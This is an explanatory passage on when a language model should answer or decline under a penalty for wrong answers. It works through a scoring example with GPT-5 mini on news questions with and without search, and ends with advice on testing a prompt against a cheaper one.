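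As before, let a right answer earn one point and a wrong one lose x. A model with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)x points on average by answering, so it should answer only if

p > x / (1 + x)

The threshold is 50% if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and 90% if it does nine times as much harm.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan's news questions, which all included the option "Not enough information to answer", show how this can affect the choice of prompt. Without search, GPT-5 mini gave about 73 right answers and 28 wrong ones, and declined 99 times. With search, it gave about 166 right answers and 6 wrong ones, and declined 28 times. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses five and declining scores zero, the totals are about 73 − 140 = −67 without search and 166 − 30 = 136 with it. Under that scoring, declining every question would have been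 better than answering from memory.

When errors have serious consequences, the prompt should explicitly allow the model to decline. This may not be enough, because models in the planning study could report that a task was impossible but recognized fewer than 10% of the impossible tasks. A safer system also asks the model each question several times and passes the question to a search tool or a person if the answers disagree.

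The last step is to test the chosen prompt against the next cheaper option on a few hundred typical questions, scoring wrong answers with the same x. If the two score about the same, the cheaper one is the better choice.
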